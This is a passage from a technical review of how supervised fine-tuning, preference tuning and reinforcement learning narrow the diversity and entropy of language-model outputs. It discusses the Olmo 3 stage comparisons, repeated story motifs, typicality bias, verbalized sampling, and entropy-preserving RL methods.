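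*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning combines smaller tasks the base model could already do into lines of reasoning it lacked. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the base model had the component skills but had not learned to combine them. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them in ways that also worked on other tasks. This is better evidence of a new ability than a rise in pass@256, because the experimenters controlled which combinations the model had already seen.

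The base model still needs some ability at every step. If its chance of getting one of the five steps right is practically zero, improving the other four achieves nothing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good solutions enough probability. *Primitives and Paths* therefore proposes measuring the effect of post-training relative to the skills a base model starts with. On this view, the same reinforcement learning could widen one model's range of solutions and narrow another's, much as the same exploration bonus helped RetNet get through the hidden path but did little for the GRU.

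## Tracing the change through the stages of post-training

Most developers release only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell what each stage of post-training did to it. The Allen Institute for AI, however, has published the weights of its Olmo 3 models after every stage, along with the training data. Researchers can therefore measure the same network before and after each stage, and neither architecture nor pretraining can explain the differences.

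### Thirteen versions of one network

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion weights. One is the base model, and three form the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its preference tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

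Three more versions form the Instruct line, which answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. The remaining six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each version gave 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature and top-p. The researchers removed any written reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

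| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones, and 16 from either finished model were as varied as about 1.8. The shared sampling settings don't explain the difference. At the higher temperature recommended for the base model, the average distance between its answers would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32, compared with 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct.

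### The same method in both directions

The Instruct row is misleading because fine-tuning for that model started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, when only 38% of the original diversity was left, rather than from the base model. The broader examples raised diversity to 62%, then preference tuning cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. In the same network, supervised fine-tuning therefore removed 62 percentage points of diversity the first time and restored 24 the second time.

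Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it pushes a model towards the variety of the fine-tuning examples, whether the model starts out more or less varied than they are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this view. It reports that models can be more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in both cases.

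Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's large loss of diversity to its use of only two teachers. That is plausible, but the Think and Instruct examples also differed in subject matter and format. Nobody has fine-tuned the base model on the Instruct examples alone, so we don't know how much diversity they would have removed from it.

Other studies disagree about which stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to supervised fine-tuning and finds that the loss gets worse with scale. The Olmo results suggest that both findings could be right for the models examined.

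The effect of preference tuning (DPO) also depended on how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed. On the six tasks where the fine-tuned Instruct model was within 24% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 19 to 63 points. On the seven where the model had already lost 47% or more, DPO removed at most 15 points. This is partly because there was less to lose, but DPO also tended to remove a smaller share of the remaining diversity on these seven tasks (5% to 34%) than on the first six (25% to 69%). A stage's share of the total loss therefore depends on the order of the stages, much as architecture's share depended on whether the exploration bonus came first.

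Reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity in the Think line and slightly lowered it in the Instruct line. About half of the average drop in the Instruct line comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where diversity fell by 37 points. Preference tuning had just raised diversity on the same problems by 21 points, so part of the fall reversed that gain.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

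The 93% for models trained only by reinforcement learning is weak evidence that this stage is harmless to diversity, because the training barely changed these models in other ways, and training that does little to a model will also do little to its diversity. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, which is the rate expected if there were no difference.

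The version rewarded for obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, is more informative. Its accuracy on IFEval, which tests this skill, rose from 45% to 60%, and the average distance between its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model at a task without narrowing its answers, at least when many different answers satisfy the reward.

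Karouzos and colleagues rank the rewards by how much of the base model's diversity they preserved. Format rewards preserved 99% and code rewards 88%, with mathematics rewards in between. The ranking is shaky, however. The 99% would be about 93% without a single programming task on which diversity doubled. A second code-trained version, which had more reinforcement learning, was also more varied than the first on all eight tasks outside mathematics, factual questions and programming.

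### Removing the written reasoning

The finished Think model reasons before it answers and the base model doesn't, so the reasoning might be making all 16 attempts similar. To check, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model go straight to its answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by about 30 on geometry. Diversity did not return in any of the cases tested, and the researchers concluded that the narrowing is in the weights.

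Their own measurements support this on 12 of the 15 tasks. On those, the average distance between answers was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, against 0.313 for the base model. But on the three summarisation tasks, diversity did rise:

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | .353 | .161 | .323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | .279 | .091 | .220 |
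| News articles (XSum) | .451 | .092 | .167 |

The summaries also got worse. On the Reddit posts, the share that an automatic judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the regained variety probably comes from poor summaries. Even so, the reasoning seems to contribute to the narrowing on these tasks.

The test also covers only final answers, so it would miss cases where a model reaches the same answer by quite different lines of reasoning. The Think model was never trained to answer without reasoning, so its behaviour with an empty reasoning section may not be typical of a model that was.

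### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Some of the lost diversity is no loss at all, because the base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance $D_a$ between all 16 answers, and the distance $D_c$ between the correct ones alone. The share of the drop that remains among correct answers is then

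$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, the finished Instruct model gives (0.135 − 0.074)/(0.172 − 0.078), or 65%. The other 35% is the disappearance of mistakes.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | .172 | .135 | .078 | .074 | 65% |
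| Algebra | .146 | .119 | .057 | .057 | 70% |
| Geometry | .198 | .145 | .101 | .087 | 60% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | .349 | .333 | .154 | .155 | 91% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | .291 | .196 | .069 | .058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | .411 | .123 | .093 | .091 | 10% |

The shares quoted in the paper's text differ somewhat: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, less than 10% for HumanEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure doesn't fit the published distances and may be the share due to mistakes.

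The HumanEval result is the least reliable. A problem counts towards $D_c$ only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved so few that its figure comes from a small and probably easy set. The paper also gives two very different accuracies for the base model on this task, 1.6% and 18%. Differences in difficulty also affect the other tasks, though less, because a model that solves more problems includes harder ones in its average. Fu and colleagues' method would avoid this by comparing equal numbers of correct attempts at the same problems.

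Embeddings may also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs directly. They broke each program into its nested parts and counted how many parts two programs share. On MBPP, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell slightly in Think and hardly changed in Instruct.

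The narrowing makes it less useful to sample a model several times and take the most common answer. On algebra problems, one of the models trained only by reinforcement learning and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49% on a single attempt, but the first model's correct answers were twice as diverse. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

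On contested questions, no checker can identify which answers are mistakes, and the measures conflict. In conversations about values and controversial topics, embedding distance fell by 78% in both finished models. The researchers also used a classifier that scores whether one answer implies or contradicts another, where 1 is neutral and higher scores mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The Think model's answers therefore still disagreed with one another about as often as before, though the researchers can't tell whether it was expressing several points of view or was inconsistent.

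All of these results come from one model family at one size. They establish that training narrowed this network's behaviour, because nothing else changed. They are less conclusive about whether the data or the training method was responsible, since the two often changed together from one stage to the next.

### Stories about lighthouses

A more specific habit might be easier to trace to particular training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

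The researchers then looked for these words elsewhere, including in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four model families whose data they could examine. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the 11 words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
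| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Post-training data is a better candidate for the source of the habit than imitation of novels or the web in general, which clearly doesn't explain it. The evidence is stronger for the names, because "Elara" is 90 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction. It is weaker for the setting, because "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in post-training fiction and "keeper" is less common.

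Of the roughly 79,000 stories in the post-training data, about 3,050 contained at least one of the 11 words. These stories made up 3.0% of those used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno emphasise the later stages, where the words are more concentrated, but about two thirds of the 3,050 stories were in the supervised fine-tuning data. The list also includes ordinary words such as "mayor" and "baker", so many of these stories may be unrelated to the lighthouse pattern.

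Hamilton and Mimno speculate that so few stories could have such a large effect because post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice. A simpler explanation may also be the source of the stories. Most came from real conversations with a chatbot, and many were fan fiction, where the user had presumably already chosen the characters, so they teach a model little about what to write when the user specifies nothing. The study doesn't report how often the words appear in answers to open requests, which is the relevant figure.

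The study also does not report how common the words were in the rejected answers, because the researchers counted only the accepted ones. DPO learns from the difference between the two, so if Elias appeared equally often in both, preference tuning would not have directly favoured the name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes the study as tracing the pattern back to its source documents, which overstates what the study found. A proper test would remove the 3,050 stories, repeat the post-training and check whether lighthouses still appear in the model's output.

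### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a more general explanation for what researchers often call mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If the raters who compare answers share this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, preference tuning will reward conventional text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues model the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

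$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability of producing it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The weight $\alpha$ measures the bias. If $\alpha$ is positive, a more predictable answer gets a higher reward than an equally good but less predictable one.

Preference tuning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

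$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Among equally good answers, the factor that contains $r_{\text{true}}$ is the same for all and cancels out, so only the exponent matters. Call it $\gamma$. Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the tuned model keeps the base model's relative probabilities for those answers. With it, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Then $\gamma$ is 3, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although nobody thought the first joke was funnier.

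To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

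The correlation is clear, but a preference for familiar text may not fully explain it. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of $\alpha$ could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. A weight of $\alpha$ on the average over $n$ tokens is equivalent to a weight of only $\alpha/n$ on the total. For jokes of 100 tokens, the $\gamma$ in the example would be 1.02 instead of 3, which would make almost no difference. The bias may therefore exist but be too weak to explain the loss of diversity.

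It also can't directly explain the largest loss in the Olmo study, which happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the Think model had seen any preference data. In addition, a GPT model rather than people judged some of Olmo's preference pairs. Human taste could still have had an indirect effect if the models that supplied the examples and judgements had themselves been tuned on human preferences.

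Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain the lighthouse stories. It should push a model towards outputs that are probable under its base model, but "Elara" is extremely rare in pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning may have introduced such names and preference tuning may then have amplified them, since preference tuning usually penalises a model for moving away from the fine-tuned model, not the base model.

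### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a model that always gives its most typical response will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, and a request for five with the most typical set of jokes, which is varied.

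The table compares three kinds of prompt: separate requests for one item each, a request for a list of five, and a request for five with probabilities. The first three rows give the average embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over several models. The last three give people's ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
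|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes from asking for a list rather than from adding probabilities. For poems and stories, human ratings suggest that the probabilities matter more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When the models were allowed up to 100 answers, Llama 8B's coverage of the possibilities rose from 92.4% with a plain request for all answers to 93.8% with probabilities added, while GPT-4o's fell from 92.8% to 87.2%.

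If asking for a plain list produces much of the added variety, there is a simpler explanation than the one Zhang and colleagues give. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the first four in context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate requests. The ability to respond sensibly to "give me five different ones" also comes largely from post-training.

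Zhang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the prompt recovers the distribution learned in pretraining. When asked directly to name a US state, models mostly output California or Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. But RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's actual training data, and a model could produce similar numbers from general knowledge of which states people mention most.

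Whichever explanation is correct, post-training changed which answer the model gives by default but left in the weights any variety that a prompt can bring back. By the researchers' own measure, the prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This contradicts Karouzos and colleagues' broader claim that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. The only such change they tested on the tuned models was removing the reasoning. The recovery doesn't contradict their main finding, because training still made the default so narrow.

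Other settings at the time of use can also affect how varied a model's answers are. Chat models normally receive each request inside a template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that these markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at a high temperature. Base models usually run without a template, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference between base and chat models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in a mixture of languages makes its answers more varied.

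Recovered variety may still be fairly superficial. Schaeffer and colleagues' reworded prompts raised embedding diversity without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* also found that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Nobody seems to have checked whether verbalized sampling does better on these deeper features, so the claim that a prompt can undo the narrowing is well supported only for the kinds of variety that embeddings and quick human ratings detect.

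## Watching entropy during reinforcement learning

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training shows how much its behaviour changed, but not how. During reinforcement learning, researchers can track the narrowing by calculating policy entropy at every update. The network's design stays the same throughout, as in the Olmo comparisons, though the design may affect how fast entropy falls.

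Entropy is already low when reinforcement learning begins. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 0.3657 nats per token for one model at that point, or about 1.4 effective options. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% to 40% of tokens had a probability above roughly 0.9999999, often because they belonged to the chat template or programming-language syntax. Entropy collapse therefore happens mainly at the remaining tokens.

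### Why rewarding success lowers entropy

Once the checker has marked a group of attempts at a problem, the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The update makes tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable by raising their scores, and makes tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable by lowering theirs.

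The model samples likely options more often, so they receive more of these adjustments. For a single choice, the expected change in the score of option $a$ is

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, \pi(a)\, A(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a)$ the option's probability and $A(a)$ its advantage. Suppose a model chooses among three approaches with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the most likely one works. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores change by +0.025, −0.015 and −0.010, and entropy falls by about 0.006 nats. If only the least likely approach works, the scores change by −0.010, −0.006 and +0.016, and entropy rises by about 0.003 nats. This rise is temporary. Once the successful approach has become the most likely one, further successes lower entropy.

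Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

For a related update rule, the second term is the advantage $A(a)$. In both versions, entropy falls when the options the model already favours earn more reward than the others. A well-pretrained model usually meets this condition, because it tends to be right when it is confident. The fall in entropy therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on the reward. The same reward would at first raise the entropy of a model that was confidently wrong.

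To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the loss of entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance was large early on, then shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was also larger for easy problems than for hard ones, as expected if the model's confidence is more reliable on easy problems.

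The derivation assumes that training can adjust each token's score separately. In a real network, the same weights produce all the scores, so raising one token's probability also shifts others. Petrenko and colleagues derived a more general formula, with an extra factor for how much the updates for two tokens change the weights in the same direction. The network's design could influence entropy through this factor, which the simpler formula omits.

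### How early the entropy goes

To see how consistent the pattern was, Cui and colleagues then trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no penalty for moving away from the reference model and no entropy bonus. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

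| Point in training | Share of the entropy loss | Share of the accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| After 200 of 2,400 updates | 73% | 76% |
| After 800 of 2,400 updates | 94% | 93% |

Entropy collapsed in models from more than one developer, but all 11 are transformers, so these runs can't show whether another architecture would lose entropy more slowly.

The researchers found that a simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

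$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Since $e^H$ is the effective number of options per token, this means that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, a model with 1.8 effective options has an accuracy of 44%, and one with 1.1 has 58%. At exactly 1 option, entropy is zero and accuracy reaches its ceiling of 60%.

Entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off together, so a good fit is not surprising. Predicting later accuracy is a harder test. Using only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms also produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, while $a$ and $b$ varied with model size and training data. The relationship between entropy and accuracy therefore seems to depend more on the starting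 model and the problems than on the algorithm.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the loss of entropy limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. The curve doesn't establish this, because a model that had learned everything it could from a set of problems would also be confident and stop improving. Testing which comes first requires keeping entropy high by some other means and checking whether accuracy rises further. When Cui and colleagues did this, accuracy did rise further. The models combined higher entropy with higher accuracy than the curve predicts, so the curve is not a fixed law. The researchers also say that the relation may not be universal, since work with other models and data has found different patterns.

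### The penalty for leaving the reference model

An obvious way to prevent collapse is to penalise the model for moving away from the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what this penalty preserves. Without typicality bias, the formula given earlier for the best possible policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

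where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is ten times as likely to give one correct answer as another. If both earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at 10 to 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

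A small difference in reward can change the odds enormously. With a gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the common answer gets the higher reward, its advantage grows from 10:1 to 220,000:1. If the rare answer gets it, the rare answer becomes 2,200 times as likely as the common one. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

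Rewards often don't distinguish between good answers, and in those cases the base model's preferences remain after training. For example, a mathematics checker that grades only the final number gives the same reward to a solution by algebra and a solution by geometry. Suppose the base model solves a problem by algebra in 50% of attempts and by geometry in 5%, and fails in the other 45%. At the optimum with a weak penalty, it uses algebra 91% of the time and geometry 9%, and almost never fails. Reinforcement learning has removed the failures, but the preference for algebra comes from the base model.

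With rewards of 0 and 1 and a weak penalty, this optimum is practically the same as sampling from the base model and discarding every failure. Investigators can therefore use the base model's correct answers as a baseline and compare their variety with that of the trained model's correct answers to the same problems. If the trained model's correct answers are less varied, the difference must come from how training optimized the objective, not from the objective itself.

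The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper therefore slightly overstates the problem. With equal rewards, the objective collapses the policy only if the base model already strongly favoured some correct answers over others. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. Both readings are mathematically correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will almost never be sampled, so it adds no variety in practice.

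Researchers also disagree about whether a different kind of penalty would help. The usual one, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the trained model's answers, while the forward version averages over the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between them matters less than the penalty's strength and the size of the rewards. Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call that choice a neglected key to preserving diversity. Judging by the formulas, both sides seem partly right. The forward version doesn't turn a small reward gap into an exponential gap in probability, but like the reverse version, it keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

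GX-Chen and colleagues tested their analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The formula explains why training didn't correct that preference, but not why the rarer answer disappeared or why some runs apparently settled on 2.

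Their remedy adds just enough reward to rare good answers to offset the lower probability the reference model gives them. For the 10-to-1 example with a $\beta$ of 0.01, the extra reward is $0.01 \times \ln 10$, or 0.023. With this change, many runs in the two-number test produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The results for open-ended questions were less clear. The base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, ordinary GRPO gave 3.96, and two versions of the remedy gave 4.14 and 4.62, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 in the base model to 0.193 with GRPO, and neither version of the remedy restored any of it (0.186 and 0.193).

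### Drift between equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the disappearance of the rarer answer. They studied training without a penalty, where any mixture of equally good answers is optimal. How the model learns then determines which mixture it ends up with. For two answers $i$ and $j$, the log of their probability ratio changes at the rate

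$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, but the more likely one still gets the larger update because the model samples it more often. Its lead grows, which makes its next update larger still.

If the three approaches again start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two both work, the first starts out 1.7 times as likely as the second. According to the equation, this ratio rises to about 3.7 when the failing approach has fallen to 1%, and to 9.5 when it has fallen to 0.1%, even though the reward is the same for both working approaches.

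Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable. With equal rewards, the growth is slower than exponential. The advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining failure rate, so the drift weakens as failures become rare, although GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, there is no update. A run that stops early enough could therefore keep useful variety.

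Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds regardless of any penalty or entropy bonus, provided the objective is still expected reward. But adding a penalty changes the objective, so the equation describes how an unpenalised run moves. A penalised run should eventually reach the optimum given by GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, which keeps the reference model's ratio. If the penalty is very weak, the run may behave much like an unpenalised one for as long as anyone trains it, which would explain the results with 1 and 2.

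The researchers illustrated the drift in a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but it ended up going almost exclusively to the one with more paths. More exploration at the start would not have helped, because the agent had already found both destinations.

Their remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each reward by the fraction of attempts in the group that gave the same answer. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give correct answer A, three give correct answer B and one fails. Each attempt that gave A then receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each that gave B receives 1/0.1875, or 5.33. The rewards for each answer total 16, so the more common answer no longer gets more reinforcement.

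Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid answers, all of which can be listed. The table gives the share of valid answers that appeared in each model's samples, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

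These large gains show that ordinary GRPO was losing variety the same network could have kept, but their size depends on the settings. On the causal graphs, the team tried 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap, and coverage ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table shows only the best result.

The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. If the answer is the final number in a mathematics problem, all correct attempts count as identical, and the scaling does not encourage different ways of solving the problem. If the answer is the full text of an essay, every attempt is unique, and the scaling multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. The method works best on tasks between these extremes, such as listing hypotheses or designing molecules.

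### Limits on a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues first tried two standard ways to keep entropy up. An entropy bonus had little effect at coefficients of 0.001 or less and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A penalty for diverging from the reference model also stabilised entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

They then looked at individual tokens. For each one, they subtracted the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiplied the two differences. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the highest 0.2%. Those few tokens alone contribute 0.006 to the overall average, and negative values among the other tokens bring it down to 0.003. Leaving out a tiny share of tokens can therefore stop the fall in entropy.

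One of their methods, Clip-Cov, leaves two in every 10,000 tokens out of the update, choosing them at random from those with high values. The other, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens with the very highest values. Both compare well with GRPO and with "clip-higher", an earlier technique for encouraging rare tokens. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

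| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The larger model gained more, especially on the difficult AIME competition problems, and the researchers suggest that it had more unused ability from pretraining. But Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on one benchmark, AMC, at both model sizes.

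Clip-higher raises a limit that many algorithms already have. To save time, these algorithms make several updates from one batch of attempts, and they stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. The upper limit never affects a token at 90%, which can't rise by 20%, but it stops a token at 1% from rising past 1.2%. It therefore holds back rare tokens that turn out to be good, and making those tokens more likely would raise entropy. DAPO, the training method that introduced clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 28%.

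These limits can change entropy even when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained with random rewards, its entropy still changed according to the upper and lower limits. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has found better answers and settled on them.

Petrenko and colleagues, most of them at Apple, adjust the strength of the intervention during training. Their method REPO changes each token's advantage to

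$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta L$$

where $L$ is how far the token's log-probability is above the average for that choice, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the correction. Likely tokens lose some advantage and unlikely ones gain some. If entropy falls below its initial level, the algorithm doubles the correction, and if entropy rises above that level, it halves it. A second method, ADAPO, moves DAPO's upper limit between 20% and 32% in the same way.

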